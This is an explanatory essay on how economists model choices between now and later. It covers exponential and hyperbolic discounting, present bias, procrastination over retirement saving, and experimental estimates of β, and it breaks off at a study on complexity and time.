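# Why people discount distant risks and delay action: present bias, retirement saving and the case of AI risk

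## How choices between now and later are modelled

Economists call any decision whose costs and benefits fall at different times an intertemporal choice. The textbook case is saving for retirement, but people also give something up now for a later gain, or a smaller later loss, when they diet, go to school, build flood walls or pay for precautions against advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it has done serious harm. The standard economic model of these decisions began as a description of one person managing her own money. Whether it also fits an electorate is a separate question.

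### The saver's problem

A worker in her twenties can spend her whole wage or save part of it for old age. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports in *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) that people who started work in 2024 face an average normal retirement age of 66.4 for men and 65.9 for women under current law. For a man who starts at 22, the OECD has put the retirement date at around 2066. A full career on an average wage should bring a pension worth 63% of net earnings on average, but less than 40% in Estonia, Ireland, Korea and Lithuania. If the worker wants more than that, she has to spend less while she is working.

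To compare spending now with spending in 2066, economists start from utility, a number for how well off a person is during some period. They write u(c) for the utility of consuming an amount c. Extra consumption usually adds less utility the more a person already has. This alone is a reason to save, because 1,000 matters more to someone living on a small pension than it did when they earned a full wage.

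The other ingredient is how much the later period counts. A discount factor is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that a person gives today to a benefit or harm at a later date. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which that weight falls as the date moves further away. Exponential discounting means using one constant rate throughout. If δ (delta) is the weight on next year, the weight on the year after is δ², and the total value of a plan is

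U = u(c₀) + δ·u(c₁) + δ²·u(c₂) + … = Σ δᵗ·u(cₜ)

where cₜ is consumption t years from now. (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write δ as 1/(1+ρ) and call ρ the discount rate. At ρ = 3% the weight falls by 2.9% a year, so the two usages hardly differ at low rates.) Small differences in the rate become very large ones over a working life:

| Yearly fall in weight | Weight after 1 year | After 10 years | After 40 years |
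|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.015 |

At a constant discount rate, the same compounding turns even slight impatience between today and tomorrow into implausible impatience over longer periods. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1% less about tomorrow than about today. At a constant daily rate, his weight on a year from now would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026, but nobody cares about forty times as much about now as about next year. A daily fall of 0.1% gives a more believable weight of 0.69 for a year from now, but it also means he cares only 0.69 times as much about year eight as about year seven, which is hard to believe. Noticeable impatience over a day is therefore evidence against a constant rate, and one reason economists turned to hyperbolic discounting and present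 bias.

The weights in the formula apply to utility, not money. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) trace this point to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who made it in 1928. Someone who can freely borrow and lend at 5% should be equally pleased with 100 now and 105 in a year, however patient she is, because she can swap one for the other. Her choice between the two sums therefore reflects the interest rate she faces, while her attitude to time affects when she consumes.

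### What ten years of delay costs

Suppose the worker puts aside 2,400 at the end of every year and earns a real return of 5%, meaning 5% after inflation. After n years the pot is

2,400 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05

Over 40 years that comes to about 290,000, and over 30 years to about 159,000. Starting ten years late reduces the pot by about 45%, although the late starter skips only a quarter of the deposits. Those skipped deposits, 24,000 in total, would have had the longest to grow and would have been worth about 130,000 by retirement. To end up with the same amount, the late starter would have to save roughly 4,360 a year.

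Waiting is not necessarily a mistake. The late starter had an extra 24,000 to spend when young, and how much that was worth against 130,000 in old age depends on the weights. One unit invested at 5% grows to 7.04 units in 40 years. Suppose a saver would otherwise consume the same amount at both ages. After applying the weights in the table, a small sum moved to old age is worth about 2.1 times its value today if her weights fall by 3% a year, and about a tenth if they fall by 10%. The 3% saver should therefore save until cutting her spending now to have more in old age would no longer make her better off. The 10% saver should not save. She has made no arithmetic error, so showing her the 290,000 may not change her mind.

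### Why a constant rate keeps plans stable

Time inconsistency means making a plan and then preferring to break it when the date comes, despite having learned nothing new. Someone who plans to go running but then twists an ankle has good reason to change the plan, as does a saver who stops her deposits after losing her job, so neither is time-inconsistent.

An exponential discounter never breaks a plan in this way. Suppose she must choose between 100 units of utility in year 10 and 110 units in year 12, with δ at 0.97. Today the options are worth 73.7 and 76.3, so she plans to wait. When year 10 arrives they are worth 100 and 103.5, and she still prefers to wait. Her ranking stays the same because the ratio of the two weights, δ¹²/δ¹⁰, is always δ², however far away the dates are. If the discount rate were higher for short delays than for long ones, the ratio would change as the dates approached,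 and the ranking could flip.

Discounting at a constant rate keeps a saver's plans consistent only if the rate also stays the same from one year to the next. If she discounts at a constant 3% this year and a constant 8% next year, her plans will change. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the properties involved. Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two dated rewards depends only on the rewards and the gap between them, however far off the pair is. They are time invariant if the person always gives the same weight to a reward a given number of years away, whatever the current date. Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. To see why the first two imply time consistency, suppose the saver prefers 110 in twelve years to 100 in ten. By time invariance, five years from now she will still prefer 110 twelve years away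 to 100 ten years away. By stationarity, she will then also prefer 110 seven years away to 100 five years away. Those are the original two rewards, so her preference between them will not have changed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency as a standard of good sense, but none in stationarity.

This distinction has a practical consequence for groups. Suppose two people share a fund and count equally, one with δ at 0.99 and the other at 0.90. The average weight they give to the future falls by 5.5% over the first year but by only about 1.2% between years 40 and 41, because the impatient partner gives almost no weight to years that distant and the average mostly reflects the patient one. Neither partner's rate has changed, but the pair behave as if their joint rate declines with distance, and they can make a plan together and later vote to undo it.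 Earlier work had concluded that any group that takes account of more than one member's preferences has this problem. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group can avoid it, but only if each member's say shrinks over time in line with his or her own discount factor. In the example, the patient partner would need about 98% of the say after 40 years. An electorate seems unlikely to adopt such a rule, so a public may reverse its long-term plans even if every voter is consistent.

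### Where the formula came from

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the discounted-utility model in a short article in 1937. It combined into a single number, the discount rate, the different motives that earlier writers had used to explain patience, as Frederick and colleagues recount. John Rae, a Scottish economist writing in 1834, thought that concern for one's heirs and habits of self-restraint encouraged saving, while the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasures discouraged it. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added that people imagine their future wants only incompletely.

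Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted to measure the utility of income from how a person spreads her spending over time, and needed a rule for comparing dates to do so. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise the sum of their discounted utilities. He also denied any link between utility in this sense and welfare, so his formula did not show what anyone ought to do. Economists adopted it anyway, both to describe behaviour and to judge public projects. Ericson and Laibson write that it does not describe behaviour accurately. Economists still use it as a benchmark because a constant rate rules out broken plans, so a broken plan is a sign that something other than constant discounting is involved.

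A single discount rate can also combine very different reasons for caring less about the future, some of them good. Frederick and colleagues reserve "time preference" for wanting utility sooner simply because it is sooner. They use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about the future, including doubt about whether the benefit will ever arrive.

### Low weight and postponement

A person's bank balance at 40 doesn't show why she has saved nothing. She may have given old age little weight, or she may have decided at 25 that she ought to save, gone on believing it, and never filled in the enrolment form.

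The exponential model can explain why a person gives the future little weight, but not why she leaves a form unfilled when she thinks it worth filling in. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, consider a task that takes effort k once and brings a benefit v in every later period. With a constant discount factor δ per period, doing the task now is worth N = δv/(1−δ) − k, and doing it one period later is worth δN. If N is positive, it is larger than δN, so she should act at once; if N is negative, she should never act. An exponential discounter therefore has no reason to put off a task she favours, as long as the task does not change.

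Real people do exactly that, and O'Donoghue and Rabin explain it by separating two comparisons. Which task a person plans to do depends mainly on its long-run benefits net of its costs. Whether she ever does it depends on how the effort it takes today compares with what she would lose by a brief delay. In the pension example, missing one month's deposit of 200 lowers the final pot by about 1,400, or half a per cent. That loss can seem too small to justify an afternoon of dull paperwork today, so she puts it off until next month, when she faces the same choice and puts it off again. Repeated for 120 months, this becomes the ten-year delay that costs 45%. For the same reason, higher stakes do not guarantee quicker action. They make the plan more valuable and often more ambitious, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a person who has self-control problems, underestimates them and has several options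 may procrastinate more on an important goal than on a trivial one.

One way to distinguish workers who give old age little weight from those who are only postponing saving is to offer a deduction from wages that starts in a year and that they cannot easily cancel. Those who are postponing will often agree, but those who give old age little weight have no more reason to sign up for next year than for this one. A vivid picture of life at 80 might help people give old age more weight, while a shorter form or a deadline targets postponement.

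The distinction also applies to public problems, at least in outline. Corvino (2021), in *Climate Change, Individual Preferences, and Procrastination*, argues that many people now accept that climate change is a serious threat and say they would pay to limit it, but keep putting off changes in their own lives. He cites a survey in which more than two thirds of Americans said they would pay a carbon tax if the money went to restoring the natural environment. This is weaker evidence of procrastination than a worker's failure to enrol in a pension she says she wants. People can agree to a hypothetical tax without paying anything, and some of them may give the distant harm very little weight when they have to pay. Much of Corvino's diagnosis depends on his starting assumption that ignorance and lack of concern are largely in the past.

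### How retirement differs from a shared catastrophe

Retirement saving is a good case for studying delay because it is well measured. But it is unusually simple, and it differs in several ways from a danger facing a whole society.

- Retirement is personal. The woman who saves is the woman who later spends. With a shared catastrophe, one person's contribution hardly changes the outcome and most of the benefit goes to others, some of them not yet born. A citizen may want the protection, feel no impatience at all, and still hope that somebody else pays for it.
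- It is nearly certain. Most workers in rich countries live to retirement age. A given catastrophe may never come, and if precautions prevent it there may be nothing to see for the money.
- It is familiar. Young workers have watched their parents and grandparents grow old, and pension planners have long records of lifespans and investment returns to work from. For an event without precedent, people have neither the memories nor the records.
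- It is gradual. A shortfall shows up in yearly statements while there is still time to do something about it, as with the late starter who saves 4,360 a year. A sudden disaster may leave no room for a late start.

Shared dangers also differ in how soon delay causes harm. Corvino points out that putting off measures against an epidemic brings deaths almost at once, which he thinks helps explain why nearly half the world's population changed its daily routine within days when Covid-19 arrived. With climate change, both the damage and the added cost of acting late come later, so in this respect it is closer to the case of the worker and her pension form.

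## Hyperbolic discounting and present bias

A saver who discounts at a constant rate has no reason to put off a pension form that she thinks worth filling in. Economists and psychologists mostly use one of two models to describe people who do put it off. Hyperbolic discounting means discounting at a rate that is high for short delays and lower for long ones. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now compared with every later date, which economists model by multiplying the value of all later outcomes by β (beta), a number below 1. Both models describe someone who is impatient about today and fairly patient about next year, but in hyperbolic discounting the impatience fades gradually as the delay grows, while in present bias the extra impatience applies only to choices between now and later.

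### From Strotz to the pigeons

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan she can today will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as she expected. The weight she gives to drinking champagne on 26 September might depend on the date itself, perhaps because it is her birthday, or on how far away the date is, which changes as time passes. Strotz proved that if distance matters, she will keep to her plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. He could see no general reason why people should discount like that.

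Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train them out of it. His evidence was anecdotal. The US Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, car dealers advertised "nothing due for two months", and people who decided to save more planned to start next month. Someone who knows she overvalues the near future can restrict her own later choices, which Strotz called precommitment, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out. He was willing to trust people to decide how much to save for the rest of their lives, as long as the plan began a couple of years after they made it.

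Economists did little with this at first, and the next step came from psychology. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein reported that experimental subjects offered two streams of reward divide their choices in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate the rewards are. The psychiatrist George Ainslie saw that if the same rule held for single choices, the value of a reward would be inversely proportional to its delay. It would drop quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Ainslie (1975) pointed out in *Specious Reward* that Strotz had drawn a curve of the same shape.

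*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews experiments in which pigeons behaved as hyperbolic discounting predicts. They preferred a larger, later portion of food while both portions were some way off, then switched to the smaller, earlier one as it came closer. Some also pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent the smaller portion from being offered later. Ainslie values the animal work because pigeons cannot be picking up hints from the experimenter or following a cultural norm. The experiments are weaker evidence about decisions that span a working life.

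### How a preference reverses

James Mazur, another psychologist, gave the curve its usual formula in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), A is the size of the reward, D its delay, V its value today and k the person's degree of impatience. Suppose a woman whose k is 0.05 per day can have 50 now or 100 in 30 days. The 100 is worth 100/2.5 = 40 to her today, so she takes the 50. Now add 60 days to both delays. The 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 100 is worth 100/5.5 = 18.2, so she plans to wait for the 100. When the 50 is ten days away, both rewards are worth 33.3 to her, and after that she will switch to the 50 if she is free to change her mind. Economists call this a preference reversal, and it cannot happen if she discounts at a constant rate.

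A k of 0.05 is steep. Madden, Begotka and colleagues (2003), in *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards*, offered 20 American college students a choice between smaller sums at once and $10 after delays of six hours to a year. When the money was real, the curve that best fitted their median choices had a k of about 0.0044. Someone like that would wait 30 days for 100 rather than take 50 today. She would still reverse over a closer pair, taking 90 today over 100 in 30 days but changing her preference once the 90 was more than about six weeks off. (Choices about money are only a rough guide to how the students weigh utility.)

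Mazur's procedure also gives a way to tell the two kinds of curve apart, which *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* sets out. The experimenter fixes both rewards and the delay to one of them, then adjusts the other delay until the subject picks each reward equally often. For a hyperbolic discounter choosing between 50 and 100 with k at 0.05, the two are equally good when

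delay to the 100 = 2 × (delay to the 50) + 20 days

Each extra day before the smaller reward makes her willing to wait two extra days for the larger one. The slope of the line equals the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller. For an exponential discounter the slope is 1 regardless of the rewards, because only the gap between the dates matters to her.

In most such comparisons, the hyperbola has fitted better. In Madden and colleagues' real-money condition, it accounted for 85% of the variation in median choices, against 73% for the exponential curve. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* reports one exception, an experiment in which the larger reward was four times the smaller, so a hyperbolic discounter's line should have had a slope of 4. The average slope was 1.1, close to the exponential prediction, although it varied widely between subjects.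 People may be able to discount at a steady rate when the task favours it.

### Laibson's two numbers

Economists took their own version from a model of society. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, were concerned with how much a generation saves when it cares about its descendants but cares about itself more. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied their weights to one person at different dates. He called the result "quasi-hyperbolic" discounting:

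U = u₀ + βδ·u₁ + βδ²·u₂ + βδ³·u₃ + …

The weights on successive periods, starting with the present, are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The long-run discount factor δ compounds with each period, while β reduces the weight on every future period once, by the same proportion. With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.97 per year, the weight falls by 32% over the first year and by 3% in every year after that. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting.

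Suppose she can have 80 now or 100 in 30 days. δ hardly lowers the value of the 100 over a month, but β brings it down to about 70, so she takes the 80. If both payments are 60 days further away, they are worth about 56 and 70, so she plans to wait for the 100. Unlike someone who follows Mazur's curve, she still prefers the 100 the day before the 80 is due, and switches only when she can have the 80 at once.

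In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) asked an audience of economists to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, then between the same two massages delayed by a week. If people discount anything that is not immediate by about half, the 20-minute massage is worth only 10 minutes of massage now, so they prefer the 15-minute one. When both massages are a week away, both are discounted by half, so they prefer the longer one.

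For unpleasant tasks the pattern is reversed, and people put them off. This is the case that matters for pensions. Ericson and Laibson give the example of exercise, which has an immediate cost c and a later health benefit b. Ignoring δ, a person skips exercise today but wants to do it tomorrow if b > c > βb. Suppose a worker has a pension form to fill in, the tedium is a cost of 80, the benefit is 100 and β is 0.7. Doing it today is worth −80 + 70 = −10, while doing it tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (−80 + 100) = 14. She decides to do it tomorrow, but tomorrow the calculation will be the same. Whether she keeps delaying for years depends partly on whether she is naive (she expects to be free of present bias later) or sophisticated (she foresees it).

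Laibson assumed that a present-biased person foresees her own future impatience. His model treats her as a series of selves, each in charge for one period and trying to limit what the next can spend. She therefore likes assets that are hard to sell, which Laibson compared to the goose that laid golden eggs. He noted that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, and that over two thirds of this was in assets that are hard to sell, including pensions and houses. This is at best suggestive evidence that people want to restrain themselves, because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, such assets usually pay more, so someone with no such wish might buy them too.

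### Does the impatience stop at "now"?

Economists chose the β-δ formula largely because it is easier to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin now think it also describes the psychology better, because nearly all the departure from constant discounting seems to them to involve the immediate present. Some experimenters delay both options, so that neither is immediate, and find little sign of a changing discount rate. β-δ predicts this result and Mazur's hyperbola does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that few studies have compared the two directly. Psychologists have mostly tested the hyperbola against the exponential, so its better fit in those tests is little evidence that it would fit better than β-δ.

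Ainslie disagrees, and his view is supported by reversals that occur when neither reward is immediate. Many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. The β-δ model predicts the same preference in both choices, because β applies equally to all four sums. A hyperbolic discounter reverses if k is above 1 per year, and the students' k of 0.0044 per day is about 1.6 per year.

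Ainslie also doubts the common account, given by George Loewenstein and others, that β reflects aroused appetite or emotion. That account may fit a smoker who can see a cigarette, but it doesn't explain postponed paperwork well. Ainslie cites failure to contribute to a retirement plan as an example of an impulse that lasts longer than any arousal could.

Ainslie's own explanation of self-control relies on the hyperbola's slow decline at long delays. Suppose the person with k at 0.05 faces four choices, 60 days apart, each between 50 at once and 100 after 30 days. If she makes each choice when it arises, she takes the 50 every time. If she has to settle all four today, the smaller rewards are worth about 75 in total and the larger ones about 79, so she chooses to wait. A person who treats today's choice as a sign of how she will choose in future may therefore wait for the larger rewards without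 anyone binding her to do so. The β-δ model can produce a similar effect, though Ainslie thinks it does so less well. He also says researchers have studied this prediction less than his others.

Another problem with the β-δ model is deciding how long "now" lasts. A model with yearly periods treats all of this year as the present, while one with daily periods applies β from tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that a month's spending may reflect 30 daily decisions, each with a small present bias. An economist who treats it as one monthly decision will estimate very large impatience, and then mispredict how the same person chooses between a pleasure today and one next month.

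### What the curves imply about thirty years ahead

The idea that hyperbolic discounting explains why distant dangers get so little attention has less support from the formulas than its popularity suggests. The first two rows below show an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter who both give next year a weight of 0.8, which means k is 0.25 per year for the hyperbolic discounter.

| Discounting | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
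|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | almost 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Present bias, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

If a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter give the same weight to an event one year away, the hyperbolic discounter gives about 95 times as much weight as the exponential one to an event 30 years away. The present-biased person gives an event one year away less weight than either of them does, but gives an event 30 years away more than twice as much weight as the hyperbolic discounter does.

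The last two rows differ only in β, which reduces the weights on next year, year 30 and year 100 by the same 30%. How fast the weight falls between those dates depends only on δ. If δ were 0.93 instead of 0.97, the 30-year weight without present bias would be 0.11 instead of 0.40, a much larger reduction than β causes. When someone chooses between a benefit in 20 years and a larger one in 30, β cancels out. Someone with a strong present bias can even give the far future more weight than a person with none. In the curves Laibson drew in 1997, the weight with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.99 exceeds the weight under exponential discounting with a δ of 0.97 after 25 periods.

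β does matter when the cost falls today. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for 1 unit of utility and gain 3 units in 30 years, and its residents share a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.97. The benefit is worth 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 now, so they will not build this year. Ask them to build next year, with the benefit in year 31, and the cost counts as 0.68 and the benefit as 0.82. They vote for next year's wall, and when next year comes they prefer to wait again. With δ at 0.8 and no present bias they would turn down both proposals, because the benefit would be worth less than 0.004. The β-δ residents want the wall and keep postponing it, while the others do not want it at any date. Present bias is thus a more direct explanation of delay in costly action than of indifference to the distant future, which depends mostly on the long-run rate.

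How patient a hyperbolic discounter looks beside an exponential one depends on where one matches their curves. If the two agree about year 30 instead of year 1, the hyperbolic discounter gives less weight to every date in between and more weight only to later dates. A steep hyperbola can also leave little weight at 30 years. The students' k would leave 0.02, although choices about $10 over one year are weak evidence for anything three decades away.

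Ainslie cites a 1992 study by Maureen Cropper and colleagues that found a similar curve over longer delays, by asking people about public programmes that would pay off up to a century later. A rate that declines over such long delays is hard to reconcile with the β-δ model with a constant δ, which allows only one drop, at the start. But people in the study only stated their preferences and did not have to give anything up at the time.

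### Other reasons to favour the present

Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for a class that includes present bias in the β sense. People have these preferences if they are more likely to choose something immediately enjoyable for the present than they would be if all the consequences were delayed by the same amount of time. Ericson and Laibson avoid the word "bias" because it assumes that the choice is a mistake. A person who takes the ice cream today and orders kale for next week can have present-focused preferences without present bias, and some preferences in the class involve no time inconsistency.

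Temptation can make it unpleasant for someone to go to the gym when she could be napping, so the option to nap makes her worse off even if she resists it. She would pay to remove that option, and her preferences are still consistent if the effort of resisting counts as a real burden. A person with present bias would pay only for a restriction that changed what she did.

Risk can produce the same pattern without a self-control problem. Suppose a promised payment may fall through, and the person waiting for it doesn't know whether the yearly chance of that is high or low. If the promise has survived for 30 years, the chance was probably low, so she should apply a smaller discount to the next year than to the first. Her discount rate falls with distance, as a hyperbolic discounter's does, but her plans stay consistent and she has no reason to restrict her own choices.

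Other models concern how people perceive the future. In one, a person discounts at a constant rate but her sense of time is compressed, so the step from today to tomorrow feels longer than a step of one day next year. In another, by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson, she sees future benefits only through noise and, knowing this, plays down whatever she thinks she sees. Ericson and Laibson sort the models by whether preferences are time-consistent and whether the person would choose to bind herself:

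| Why the present wins | Time-consistent preferences? | Would she bind herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias that she at least partly foresees | No | Yes |
| Present bias that she does not foresee | No | No |
| Temptation that is costly to resist | Yes | Yes |
| Risk that the later reward is lost | Yes | No |
| Compressed sense of time | No | No |
| Noisy view of future benefits | Yes | No |

The "yes" entries in the last column are predictions about an idealised world. Laibson has argued that uncertainty about the future can deter even a fully sophisticated person from restricting her own future choices, so people who don't restrict theirs may still be present-biased.

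The remedies differ too. A locked account may help a worker who expects to put off saving, but a worker who doubts that her pension fund will still exist in 2066 needs a safer fund.

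## What the experiments on present bias show

The worked examples above used a β of 0.7 to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers who have measured β have published averages ranging from 0.66 to almost 1. Much of this variation depends on what subjects are choosing between and how the experimenter asks.

### How researchers measure β

The most popular tool is the choice list. (Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, found it behind half of the 81 estimates they collected.) A subject chooses, row after row, between $50 in a month and a sum today that gets smaller in each row. The row where she switches shows how much money today she considers as good as the later $50. She then fills in the same list with both dates a month further away. Suppose she switches at $44 when the smaller sum would come today, and at $48 when it would come in a month. If utility rises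 in proportion to money, the β-δ model gives

44 = 50βδ and 48 = 50δ

so δ is 0.96 a month and β is 44/48, or about 0.92.

A front-end delay moves both payments back by the same amount. Many researchers don't use one. They offer a range of delays and fit the β-δ formula to the resulting curve, so their estimate of β reflects any steepness near the present that a constant discount rate cannot explain, whatever its cause.

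Estimating a discount rate from choice lists also requires an assumption about how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets more of it, and a wrong assumption can distort the estimate. In 2012 James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger proposed the convex time budget, in which a subject divides a sum between two dates. She might split $20 between today and three weeks from now, when each dollar she gives up today pays up to $1.43. How her split changes with that exchange rate shows how quickly extra money loses value for her, and how it changes with the length of the delay gives δ. β comes from how much more she takes at the sooner date when that date is today than when it is in the future.

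Real-effort experiments often use the same dividing procedure but replace the money with tedious work, which the subjects then have to do.

### Why choices over money can mislead

β concerns the moment when people enjoy or suffer something, and a subject who puts her $50 in the bank gets no immediate pleasure from it. If she can also borrow and save freely, as in Ramsey's argument, she could be strongly present-biased about food or paperwork and show no sign of it in a money experiment. Someone else might have no present bias but look very impatient because her account is empty the day before payday.

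Experimenters reply, according to *How soon is now?*, that subjects may "narrowly bracket" their choices, ignoring their savings and treating each payment as if they would consume it on the day it arrives. Many experiments have supported this idea, but more recent ones have cast doubt on it.

Trust is another difficulty, because a promised payment is less certain than cash in hand. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes a test by Andreoni and Sprenger in which subjects preferred a certain payment soon to a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. When both chances were halved, to 50% and 40%, subjects looked more patient. Someone who weighted each payment by its probability and delay would have chosen the same way both times. Doubt about the later payment can therefore look like present bias.

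Researchers now try to make payments on the two dates equally reliable and convenient, for instance by paying half the participation fee on each. Several teams that did so found almost no time inconsistency over money on average. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, however, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) regard trust and transaction costs as minor problems that many earlier experimenters had already controlled well.

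### Chores and cash in the same people

Augenblick and colleagues measured β for work and for money in the same group of people. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment and gave them deliberately pointless jobs, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, which took just under a minute per task. In week 1, the subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates between sooner and later work. In week 2, on the day the sooner work was due, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. One of each person's 20 allocations was picked at random, and that person had to carry it out.

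Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the choices affected when people worked but not what they earned. Subjects also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week whatever they chose, so nobody could avoid the nuisance of logging in by shifting all their work to one date.

The 80 subjects in the main analysis gave week 2 an average of 26.6 tasks when they decided a week ahead and 24.1 when they decided on the day. The estimated β for effort was 0.888. To see what that means for one person, take the even exchange rate, with 50 tasks to divide. The estimated δ was 1, so it drops out, and the subject's best division on the day satisfies

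(e₁ + 10) / (e₂ + 10) = β^(1/(γ−1))

where e₁ and e₂ are the tasks she does now and next week, the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks, and γ (gamma), estimated at 1.59, measures how quickly work becomes more tiresome as it piles up. A week ahead she plans 25 and 25. On the day she does 21 or 22 and leaves the rest.

The same people behaved almost consistently with money. They divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and collected any immediate payment as cash in the laboratory. The estimated β was 0.974 using all the delays and 0.988 using only the three-week delays. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Augenblick and colleagues again describe the inconsistency over money as very limited in the 2015 journal version.

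A subject's β for money was almost uncorrelated with her β for work (−0.05), so a money test would not have helped identify the people who put off chores. But this may depend on the goods, since Cheung and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between money and food in an experiment with Chinese teenagers. Subjects also varied a lot in their bias about work. By the team's cut-off, 56% were present-biased, while 29% had the opposite bias and took on more work when the day came than they had chosen in advance.

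In week 4, before a second round, subjects could choose whether the draw would give a 90% chance of counting to their advance plan or to their decision on the day. Someone who foresees her own present bias should want the advance plan to count. When that option was free, 59% chose it, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. The 59% is weak evidence that subjects foresaw their bias, because random choice would have produced 50%. Their earlier behaviour is better evidence. In the first round, those who later chose to commit had cut their week-2 work by 3.6 tasks on the day, compared with 0.9 for the others.

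Ericson and Laibson list the low willingness to pay for commitment among the field's open questions. An experiment by Gibson and his co-authors points to one possible answer. People may put work off because they overestimate how much free time they will have later, and someone who expects a quiet week sees no need to restrict herself. To distinguish this over-optimism from present bias, the team looked at how subjects reacted to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency in those choices and were consistent with over-optimism.

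### What the estimates average to

Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using convex time budgets. Cheung and colleagues accepted any method but generally took only one estimate from each dataset, for a total of 81 estimates from 62 papers. Both teams checked for selective reporting. Researchers expect β to be below 1, so a small, noisy study that finds 1.1 may go unpublished. If no results are missing, noisy estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones, so if the noisy ones are mostly low, some high ones have probably gone unreported.

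| Average β | Money | Effort and other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, before correction | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 0.91 (effort only) |
| Imai and colleagues, after correction | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.93 by two methods, 0.99 by another |
| Cheung and colleagues, before correction | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, after correction | 0.87 | no correction, because they found no sign of selective reporting |

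The corrected figure of 0.99 for effort would mean that there is almost no present bias there either. It comes from fitting a line through the estimates and using it to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. That line is based on only 24 estimates from nine studies, and statisticians have found no correction method that works best in all circumstances. In the 2021 journal version, Imai and colleagues call the selective reporting modest but say that correcting for it weakens the difference between money and other rewards.

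The two teams disagree more about money, where one puts β near 1 and the other well below it. Part of the disagreement comes from how β was measured. When Cheung and colleagues looked only at convex time budgets they got 0.98, so their lower overall figure comes from the other methods, chiefly choice lists. However, the gap between methods was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for other differences between the studies. Studies of the general adult population also found more present bias than studies of students. A few very low estimates also pull the average down, and the median was 0.96 for money and 0.86 for other goods.

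Imai and colleagues found more present bias in money experiments when subjects received the earlier payment before leaving than when it came later the same day. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. These results fit the β-δ model, in which the value of rewards drops sharply after the present, better than a gradual decline over months, though they suggest that the present may last less than a day.

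Differences in present bias between countries are harder to establish. Imai and colleagues collected studies from 29 countries, but a third of those studies used data from the United States. About three quarters of the papers that Cheung and colleagues used report on developed countries. Cheung and colleagues report stronger present bias in Europe than in North America in their introduction, but the reverse in their results and discussion, so the comparison is of little use. Some large international surveys link patience to economic development and schooling. But a country's general patience could reflect δ as easily as β, so it cannot show where present bias is strongest.

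### A hyperbolic curve with no delay in it

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked whether the hyperbolic pattern depends on waiting at all. Working out what $50 in three years is worth today requires combining the sum, the delay and a discount rate. People who find this hard may give rough answers that change too little as the delay grows.

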